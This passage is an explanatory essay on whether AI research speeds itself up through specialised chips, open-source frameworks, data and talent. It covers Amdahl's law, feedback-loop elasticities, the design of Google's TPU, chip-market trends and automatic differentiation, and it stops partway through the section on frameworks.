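# Feedback loops in AI research: specialised chips, open-source tools, data and graduate talent

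## The argument that AI research speeds itself up, and how to test it

AI research is designing, training and testing computer systems that recognise speech, translate text, write software or do other tasks that used to require a person. Since about 2012 most of it has concerned neural networks, which are programs with very many adjustable values (parameters) that a training procedure tunes until the network's answers fit a set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three drivers of progress, which are compute (the hardware, software and infrastructure that carry out the calculations), algorithms and data. People also drive progress, because they supply the ideas.

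In the 2010s some forecasters concluded from the growth of these inputs that AI research would accelerate. Chip makers had started to build processors for neural networks, the main software was free, companies were collecting more and more data, and many able PhD students were moving into machine learning and data science. Some forecasters also proposed that the process would reinforce itself, with better AI attracting the money and talent to improve it further. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the growth of the inputs, because they can grow without speeding up research, and even if research does speed up, it can do so once without continuing to accelerate.

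### From an idea to a result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to a network's design will let it learn from fewer examples. To test this, she first writes code. Much of what she needs already exists in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch for building and training networks, but she has to write the new part, connect it to the existing code and find the bugs, many of which make the results worse without producing an error message. She also has to find or collect data, remove duplicate and mislabelled examples, and set some aside so that she can test the network on examples it wasn't trained on.

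Then she runs the experiment, training one network with the change and one without it, ideally several of each, because chance alone makes two training runs come out differently. The experiment can take minutes or weeks. Afterwards she decides whether the difference is real and what to try next. Often the idea has failed, or has half worked for a reason she doesn't yet understand, and she repeats the process. Researchers call each cycle an iteration. Experimental compute is the computation used in these experiments, as distinct from training compute, which is used in the final training run of a finished model.

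Faster chips reduce the time needed to run an experiment, free software reduces the time needed to code it, and a ready-made dataset reduces the time needed to gather its data. An extra researcher seldom shortens anyone else's experiment but can run another one at the same time.

### The argument in the 2010s

An engineer who had spent nine months reading AI research gave the plainest version of the argument in a 2017 essay on HackerNoon, a technology site. The engineer argued that iteration speed limits the pace of progress in any field. Friends doing PhDs in AI rarely used more than one computer per experiment, and an experiment could take days. The engineer expected new machines, such as those the start-up Graphcore was designing, to behave like one very large computer and cut the days to minutes, after which progress would speed up quickly. The engineer did not expect diminishing returns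 any time soon from the money pouring into the field, and now gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 10–20 years, rather than 50–100.

In the essay, the PhD students didn't much mind waiting a few days, which complicates the forecast. They could have spread an experiment over many machines, but that took extra programming, and they preferred to spend the time changing the design. For them, programming time was scarcer than computing time. A single fast machine would have spared them both the wait and the extra programming, which is the engineer's point, but cheaper ordinary machines would have helped much less.

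Alexey Turchin made a broader case in 2018 in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. He wanted the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI rather than the median one, reasoning that people who use a bridge need to know how soon it might collapse, and he placed that date within the following 10–20 years. Much of his case rested on hardware. He conceded that, by one estimate, calculations per dollar on graphics chips improved only tenfold in 10–16 years. But he thought the computing power available to AI researchers was a better measure, and this was growing far faster because they had switched to specialised chips, their budgets had risen and their machines had become larger. He relied on OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which estimated that the compute used to train individual models grew roughly tenfold each year and attributed part of that growth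 to custom hardware.

Turchin also argued that larger computers change how research is done. Shorter experiments save on salaries and let people test new ideas sooner, and some experiments won't run on a small machine at all. He said industry had set up a positive feedback loop of money, talent, results and expectations. He reported that enrolment in machine-learning courses at major universities had grown about tenfold between 2007 and 2017. If good ideas come to researchers at random, more researchers will produce more good ideas per year, and a century of work at the old pace might take only a few years.

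Turchin also named some factors that slow progress. Nobody can read all the new papers or test all the ideas, so extra researchers add less and less. Spending could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before it was limited by the size of the world hardware market, and tenfold growth a year from spending alone would reach that limit in two or three years. He expected the trends to last for the next few years but not for the next 10–20.

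Elon Musk made a shorter version of this argument at a conference about the International Space Station. Crosbie's *Elon Musk Explains How A.I. is Advancing "Like a Tidal Wave"* reports that he described a "double exponential", in which hardware improves exponentially and the software talent going into AI also grows exponentially. Musk added that chips designed for neural networks would soon outperform graphics chips by another factor of ten.

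The version of the argument with four inputs (chips, free software, data and PhD talent) combines ideas from several sources. Turchin came closest to stating all of it, but the parts are scattered through his paper, and he wrote about machine-learning students, not PhDs leaving other fields. He described open libraries and free courses as layers of an "intellect stack" that runs from the chip up to the programmer. O'Reilly's *Assessing progress in automation technologies* credited datasets, hardware and software tools, and a culture of sharing. The investor Matt Turck wrote about talent, data and computing power, and passed on a complaint he kept hearing from researchers that start-ups struggled to attract new machine-learning PhDs and universities struggled even more to keep them. Dean (2022) later looked back on the period in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* and gave joint credit to specialised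 hardware and open-source frameworks.

### How much one faster stage can do

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are spent waiting for computation, 30 on coding, 20 on data and 10 on thinking. These figures are illustrative, and real projects differ a great deal. Chips ten times as fast would cut the waiting from 40 hours to 4. Better software that made coding three times as fast would then cut the coding from 30 hours to 10.

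| Stage | Hours at the start | Chips 10× as fast | Coding 3× as fast as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for computation | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Coding | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Thinking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 44 |
| Speed of the project | 1 | 1.56 | 2.27 |

A tenfold improvement in chips has made the project about one and a half times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If each stage takes a share f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole is 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …). The stages that nobody has improved limit the overall gain. With infinitely fast chips, the other 60 hours remain, so the project can be at most 1.67 times as fast. If coding were instant too, the limit would rise to 3.33. Even if everything except thinking took no time, the researcher would still need her ten hours,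 so the project could be at most ten times as fast.

An input that holds back the whole process in this way, however much the others grow, is a bottleneck. When that input improves enough, another becomes the bottleneck. Waiting takes 40 of the original 100 hours, but only 4 of the 64 that remain after the first improvement, so a second tenfold improvement in chips would speed up the project by about 6%.

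Economists describe the same thing with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In this example, the elasticity of research speed with respect to chip speed equals the share of time spent waiting. It starts at 0.4, so chips that are 1% faster make the project about 0.4% faster. After the tenfold improvement, it falls to about 0.06. An elasticity measured while chips are scarce is therefore a poor guide to what happens once they are plentiful.

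The arithmetic assumes that the stages follow one another and that the work stays the same, and neither is quite true. A researcher can write the next experiment while the last one runs, so she never lost the full 40 hours, and faster chips gain her less. But people with faster chips rarely do the same project in less time. They run larger experiments, or test fifty variants where they would once have used reasoning to narrow the choice to two, and that may be worth more than the hours saved. The figure of 1.56 could therefore be wrong in either direction. The ceiling is firmer, because it moves only if the abundant input can replace the scarce one. Reading is one kind of work that chips did little to shorten. The engineer who wrote the HackerNoon essay had often brought up relevant papers at OpenAI that colleagues hadn't read.

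### Faster research and accelerating research

If a laboratory that finishes 100 such projects a year buys the faster chips, it will finish 156 a year from then on. This is a one-off speed-up, because the rate of research rises once and then stays constant. The rate will rise again only if there is another improvement, which can come from outside the laboratory, such as a better product from a chip maker, or from the laboratory's own results.

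A feedback loop exists when the output of AI research returns as more or better input to AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback effects of some kind and that AI has had them for a long time. The strength of a loop therefore matters much more than its existence.

One feedback loop involves algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure they give, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably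 trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Research produces these gains, which in turn reduce the compute needed for the next round of experiments.

Diminishing returns counteract this feedback, because each further improvement tends to take more research effort than the last. Suppose outside inputs (human researchers, chips and money) stay fixed, and the loop alone raises the laboratory's speed by 20% in the first year. If the next years bring 10% and then 5%, the loop is real but weakening. If every year brings 20%, growth is steady and exponential. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the yearly gain itself rises, say to 25% and then 30%, without any growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues place the dividing line at a total elasticity of one, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence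 Explosion?* describes a plausible way to cross it through software alone, once AI systems can do all of AI research and development.

Musk's "double exponential" looks weaker once the growth rates are combined. If hardware improves by 50% a year, talent grows by 20% a year, and progress is the product of the two, progress grows by 80% a year. That is very fast, but the rate is constant, so the growth is an ordinary exponential. It also continues only if somebody keeps supplying the hardware and talent.

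One contemporary objection was that progress wasn't accelerating at all. The forum user Raemon (2018), in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, counted specialised chips among the reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but also reported Sarah Constantin's finding that performance had improved in a fairly straight line, even after the arrival of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Turchin's own evidence fits hers. He cited an experiment in which image recognition improved with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal step in performance took ten times as many images as the one before. With returns like these, exponential growth in data produces only a straight line in performance. However, a straight line is weak evidence about the speed of research when the test score is capped at 100%, because such a score can't grow exponentially for long whatever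 the researchers are doing.

### Three tests for each input

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed measuring research effort, hardware and data and comparing them with the historical rate of progress. Ten years later, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) says that the literature still had no satisfactory measure of overall progress, no suitable data on usable computing power and no account of labour. For any one input, however, the argument can be reduced to three questions.

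1. Has the input grown, or become cheaper?
2. Does more of it speed up AI research?
3. Does faster AI research bring back more of it?

An input forms a working loop only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 10% more AI research brings in 5% more data, and 10% more data speeds up research by 2%. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.2, and their product is 0.1, so a 10% rise in research leads to a further 1% rise. If either elasticity is zero, there is no further rise. The question about growth checks the other two, because a link that looks strong on paper has had no effect if the input never increased.

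Growth is the easiest of the three to establish, and most of the 2010s argument consists of evidence for it. It is harder to show that an input speeds up research, because the same input often improves AI in two ways. Brundage distinguished the two for hardware. A faster chip lets a developer train a larger network on more data, which makes the system better even if nobody has learned anything new. It also lets researchers run more experiments in a given time and find better algorithms sooner. Only the second effect speeds up research. OpenAI's figure of tenfold annual growth measures the compute used to train single models, so by itself it shows very little about how fast researchers were testing ideas.

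Researchers' own estimates have the same problem. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the previous decade if only half as much of each of five inputs had been available. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, though they judged all five effects substantial. However, progress in capabilities includes gains from simply training larger networks. An unexpectedly large number of respondents also answered that progress would have fallen by exactly 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

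The 2010s writers paid least attention to whether research brings back more of the input. In Turchin's loop, good results raise investors' expectations, and investors then pay for chips and salaries. That can work, but investors may change their minds, and money can also arrive for reasons that have little to do with research results. Graphics chips were cheap and made experiments much faster, but AI research had done next to nothing to bring them about. They already existed when AI researchers took them up around 2012, because people wanted better video games. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed for neural networks, is a better candidate for such a loop, since Google would have had no reason to build it without AI research.

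## Specialised chips

Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) because of a forecast about voice search. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the company had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but held off because the few programs that could use them already ran on spare capacity at almost no extra cost. Then a 2013 projection showed that if users searched by voice for three minutes a day, using neural networks to recognise their speech would force Google to double its data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

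This was a small feedback loop, since AI research had made speech recognition good enough to create the demand that led Google to build the chip. However, the first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained, which is called inference. Google kept buying ordinary GPUs (graphics processing units) for training, so the loop had improved its products, but its researchers still used the same chips as everyone else.

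### Why neural networks suit special hardware

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For each output, it multiplies every input by a weight (one of the network's parameters), adds up the products, and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. With 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this takes 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions for a single example. This multiplying and adding is called matrix multiplication, and it accounts for most of a network's computing.

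Matrix multiplication is very predictable. An ordinary processor (a CPU) must run programs whose next step depends on the last result, so its designers add elaborate circuits that predict what comes next. A chip that only multiplies matrices needs almost none of them, and control circuits occupy just 2% of the first TPU.

Many neural networks also give good answers when engineers round each weight to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits to store. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit whole-number multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and the savings for addition are larger.

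Much of the remaining energy use comes from moving data. Reading a number from a large memory uses much more energy than doing arithmetic with it, so a good design keeps data close to the arithmetic circuits and uses each number many times before fetching another.

### How a systolic array works

The TPU does this with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours in step. Each cell holds one weight. For example, a tiny layer might have two inputs, 3 and 5, and two outputs. The top row of the grid would hold 2 and 4, the weights for the input 3, and the bottom row would hold 1 and 6, the weights for the input 5.

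1. The 3 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2, sends the result (6) down and passes the 3 to the right.
2. The 5 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 1 and adds the 6 from above. The first output, 11, leaves the grid. Meanwhile the top-right cell multiplies the 3 by 4 and sends 12 down.
3. The 5 reaches the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 6 and adds the 12. The second output, 42, leaves the grid.

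The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it twice. The next pair of inputs can follow one step behind, so once the grid is full, every cell is in use at every step.

Google's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, so the chip could read each input once and use it in 256 multiplications. Each of the 65,536 cells could do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, giving the chip a maximum of 92 trillion operations a second. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) notes that a systolic array packs arithmetic units more densely than a GPU, and that nobody had made a commercially successful processor from one before.

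Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using at the time. They ran six networks representing 95% of Google's inference work. On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, but the results varied greatly.

| Network | Trillion operations per second (maximum 92) | Speed relative to the GPU |
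|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 1 | 12.3 | 16.7× |
| Fully connected network 2 | 9.7 | 60.0× |
| Recurrent network 1 | 3.7 | 8.0× |
| Recurrent network 2 | 2.8 | 1.0× |
| Convolutional network 1 | 86.0 | 25.4× |
| Convolutional network 2 | 14.1 | 26.3× |

Most of the slow networks were held up by the time it took to read weights from memory. To stay fully busy, the TPU needed to do about 1,350 operations for each byte of weights it read, but the first fully connected network required only 200. When the engineers modelled a TPU with the GPU's faster memory, it ran about three times as fast on average. Enlarging the grid to 512 by 512 cells made the TPU slightly slower. A matrix of 600 by 600 weights needs nine passes through the smaller grid and four through the larger one, but each pass through the larger grid takes four times as long.

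The TPU's 15-fold advantage over the GPU also depended on a response deadline. Because users dislike waiting, one application had to respond within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The GPU worked best on large batches, which took too long, so within the limit it reached only 37% of its maximum output, compared with 80% for the TPU. A researcher training a network overnight has no such deadline, so even if the first TPU had been able to train networks, the measured gain would probably have overstated its value for experiments.

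### The accelerators of 2026

Engineers call any chip built or adapted for this kind of arithmetic an accelerator. Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, could train networks as well as run them. Nvidia added units called tensor cores to its GPUs to multiply small matrices directly. Nvidia's current graphics chips are therefore largely neural-network chips, and GPUs and TPUs differ much less than they used to.

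*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell generation took most of the spending in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has recently begun shipping the next generation, Rubin.

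Google's TPUs are now a large second source of AI chips. One TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100s by the measure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, so it does not account for the memory problem that held back the first TPU. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

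### Where the growth in computation came from

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and attributes this mainly to larger machines, some of which now have more than 100,000 AI chips. OpenAI's earlier estimate of tenfold annual growth, on which Turchin relied, did not hold as a long-run trend.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the whole industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This capacity equals the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, and also the money spent multiplied by the performance each dollar buys (price-performance). Epoch AI has measured some of these quantities, and the others can be calculated by division.

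| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | 2.5× | Epoch AI, since 2024 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 |
| Spending on chips | about 1.7× | 2.5 ÷ 1.49 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | Epoch AI, since 2015 |
| Number of chips | about 1.6× | 2.5 ÷ 1.6 |

The calculated figures are rough because the data cover different periods. But the spending figure agrees with a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing at about 70% a year. More than half of the growth in capacity, on a logarithmic scale, has come from buyers spending more. If spending stayed level and price-performance kept improving as before, new capacity would grow by about 50% a year instead of 150%.

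Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% average therefore includes one large jump, and extrapolating it very far would be unwise. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has grown by 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

Specialisation is harder to isolate, because the same new chip usually has more transistors, a better layout and support for shorter numbers. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance at a fixed 16-bit number format grew by 36% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and formats made for machine learning. Performance per chip in machine-learning use grew by about 60% a year. It therefore outgrew 16-bit performance by roughly 18%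 a year, which would compound to a factor of five in ten years. This is only a rough guide to the effect of specialisation, partly because some of Rahman's 36% comes from designing chips for AI.

Google gets cheaper computation from its custom chips than from GPUs, though some of the advantage comes from owning the design. In Epoch AI's comparison for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times the peak performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100. The comparison used the price Google paid its manufacturing partners for the TPU, but the price customers paid Nvidia for the H100, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

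### Gains that come only once

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialisation gives diminishing returns. A designer has a limited number of transistors and gains a great deal by moving them from general-purpose work to the one calculation that matters. Once most of the transistors are doing useful work, further progress depends on having more or better ones. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), which summarises the argument, adds that heat prevents a chip from using all its transistors at once. As the number of usable transistors stops growing, the designer runs out of ways to improve the chip, a limit Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the accelerator wall.

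The history of number formats fits their argument well. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 to 4 makes it about eight times faster. Epoch AI judges that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that there is little or no room to go lower.

Chips as a whole are still improving. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year comes from a measure that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher merely because it runs faster on shorter numbers. The improvement must have come from elsewhere, including denser transistors and better designs. These sources can dwindle too, and chip makers have needed more and more researchers to sustain them. The evidence so far suggests that the switch to specialised hardware was largely a one-off speed-up, on top of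 a slower improvement that began earlier and continues.

### Do chips speed up research, or only products?

OpenAI's spending shows that at least one leading company used some of its new chips for research, not only to serve customers and train larger models. If a laboratory used all its new chips for those two purposes, its research would be no faster.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing bill from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $3 billion on training. It also spread some research costs over several years, and Epoch AI assumed that 2024's share was $2 billion. Training and research together therefore came to about $5 billion in research and development (R&D) spending. Epoch AI then estimated, from the size of each run and the price of renting GPUs, that the final training runs of the models OpenAI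 released around that period cost only about $500 million in total.

OpenAI spent the other 90% on experiments, basic research, synthetic data (model-generated training examples) and models it never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

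All these estimates are uncertain. OpenAI's documents included projections for the last months of 2024, and Epoch AI doesn't know how the company separated "research" from "training". The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle during debugging, so their share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending. Still, final runs would be the majority only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of five at OpenAI and more than two at MiniMax.

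Research computing has also kept growing, though its share has fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its computing budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. Applied to the capacity figures, those shares suggest that the computation available for R&D roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A run of that size can now be done as an experiment.

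So the richest companies do use large numbers of chips for research. Spending billions on experiments makes sense only if they expect to learn from them, but we can't tell from their spending how much slower they would have learned with half the chips. Researchers elsewhere may have gained much less. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up supply. A university group that rents its computers can end up paying more for its experiments even as the price-performance of new chips improves.

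### AI systems that help design chips

Better AI could improve chips directly by doing part of the engineers' work. The best-known example is a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where the large blocks of a chip should go. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*. The system places one block after another on a grid, receives a score based on wiring length and how crowded the layout is, and learns from many attempts. Its creators reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used it for several generations of TPU.

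Other chip designers disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method from the published material and tested it on public designs, where older techniques and a commercial program often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and skipped the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips. They argued that because the method improves with practice, skipping that stage would make it perform badly.

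The objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't establish the original claim. The strongest evidence for that claim is Google's own use of the layouts, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the TPU designs are secret. Even if Google is right, the effect on AI research would be modest. Google reported that the layouts for its Trillium TPU used about 6% less wiring than the human layouts. Shorter wires reduce power use and delay somewhat, but 6% less wiring doesn't make the chip 6% faster, and layout is only one stage of chip design.

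AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a clearer link back to research. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, a separate test runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes (Novikov et al., 2025). AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. For a future TPU, Google accepted a small circuit simplification that the system proposed.

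These savings are easier to believe than a comparison between layouts, because Google can measure running times directly, but they are small. Making a routine 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up about a twentieth of that time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace it grows by 0.7% in a little over two days. The feedback loop exists, since models sped up the training of their successors, but in these cases it contributed far less than buying more chips.

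### Revenue, expectations and their limits

Money is the stronger feedback path. Better research produces better models, customers pay to use them, and the companies spend the revenue on more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's or quarter's sales scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

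Turchin's loop of money, talent, results and expectations has therefore worked so far, on a scale that few people imagined in 2018. It depends heavily on expectations. Total capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output, and the AI companies' revenue is nowhere near enough to cover it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, who need to believe that the returns will come.

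The feedback loop is also weaker because many AI chips are not used for research. More customers means more inference, which uses the same chips as research, so R&D's share of OpenAI's computing fell as the company grew. Much of the world's AI computing also goes to other work, such as choosing the advertisements and posts that people see on social media. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing.

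This leaves the laboratories some room to grow faster than the chip industry, but not for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry does too, which would require annual capital spending to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop research, because new chips would still add to the stock and laboratories could keep learning from the computing power they have.

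Factory capacity may become a limit sooner. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, rather than the supply of processors themselves. Three firms make most of this memory. A better chip design doesn't help much if the manufacturer can't get enough memory for it, and new factories take years to build.

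Electricity is another constraint. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable with the peak demand of New York State. Newer chips do more computation per watt, with Nvidia's B200 from 2024 doing about three times as much as its A100 from 2020. But Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips needs roughly as much power as before. If spending on chips grows by 70% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about as fast, and supplying it requires new power stations and grid connections.

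### Ideas that don't fit the chips

Sara Hooker raised a different worry in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back in this way for decades, until GPUs happened to suit them. Specialised chips make the winning ideas harder to displace. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition whose unusual operations run slowly on existing accelerators. A researcher who wants to test such an idea may wait much longer for each result, and may reasonably choose another topic.

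Google's measurements of the first TPU illustrate her point. The chip reached 86 trillion operations a second on one convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, but fewer than 4 trillion on either of the two recurrent networks tested, which process a sequence one step at a time. From 2017, researchers working on language largely replaced recurrent networks with the transformer, which handles a whole sequence at once during training and so gives the chip large matrices to multiply. The transformer's inventors rightly presented this as an advantage, but nobody knows what recurrent networks would have achieved on hardware that suited them equally well.

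The usual reply is that running well on cheap hardware is part of an idea's merit. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use growing computing power had outperformed methods built on human insight. On this view, the ideas that succeed because they suit the available hardware are usually the right ones. Chip designers can also follow the research, as Nvidia did when it added tensor cores to its GPUs.

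This answers Hooker only in part, because chip designers follow ideas that are already popular and can misjudge even those. Jouppi and colleagues complained that all nine neural-network papers at a leading chip-design conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, which made up 5% of the work in Google's data centres. Sutton's examples also come from the methods that people had the hardware to try. Specialised chips therefore speed up research unevenly. They allow many more experiments on variations of the current design but may discourage experiments on designs that would replace it.

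### What became of the start-ups

The very large computers that the HackerNoon engineer hoped for were built, but they mostly consist of thousands of Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs wired together. Graphcore, the British start-up named in the essay, sold few chips, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in.

Graphcore took the principle of keeping data close to the arithmetic further than its rivals did. Its second-generation chip had about 900 megabytes of on-board memory, which was a lot for a single chip and worked well for the networks of 2017. Researchers then found that much larger networks did better. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 350 gigabytes, the on-board memory of nearly 400 such chips. Graphcore had to rely on slower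 memory outside the chip for models of that size. Its customers also had to adapt software that already ran on Nvidia's GPUs.

Other start-ups did better by selling fast inference. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, founded Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for about $20 billion, according to CNBC. Cerebras, which makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, won a contract from OpenAI in January 2026, reportedly worth more than $10 billion. Both deals were mainly intended to help answer users quickly, the same need that had led Google to build the first TPU.

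## Open-source software, shared models and public benchmarks

Graphcore's customers had to adapt their software because most AI researchers write programs with the same few frameworks, and those frameworks already ran well on Nvidia's GPUs. The frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code for free. Coding took 30 hours of the illustrative 100-hour project. It would have taken far longer without a framework, mainly because the researchers would have had to work out the calculus themselves.

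### What a framework does

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To do this, the program calculates a derivative for each parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A network with 100 million parameters has 100 million derivatives.

Take a network with one parameter, w. It multiplies its input by w to make a prediction, and its loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 5 and w is 3.

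1. Working forwards, the prediction is 3 × 2 = 6 and the loss is (6 − 5)² = 1.
2. Working backwards from the last step, the derivative of a square is twice the number squared. The loss therefore rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 for each unit by which the prediction rises.
3. The prediction rises by 2 for each unit by which w rises, because the input is 2.
4. Multiplying the two rates gives the derivative of the loss with respect to w, which is 2 × 2 = 4.

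Raising w by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.04, so training should lower w. If it lowers w by a tenth of the derivative, to 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.04.

A framework computes derivatives by automatic differentiation. It contains the derivative rule for each basic operation, records which operations the program runs, and multiplies the derivatives together from the last step to the first. One backward pass gives the derivative for every parameter and takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass. Estimating the derivatives by changing the parameters one at a time and rerunning the network would take 124 million extra runs for the smallest version of GPT-2.

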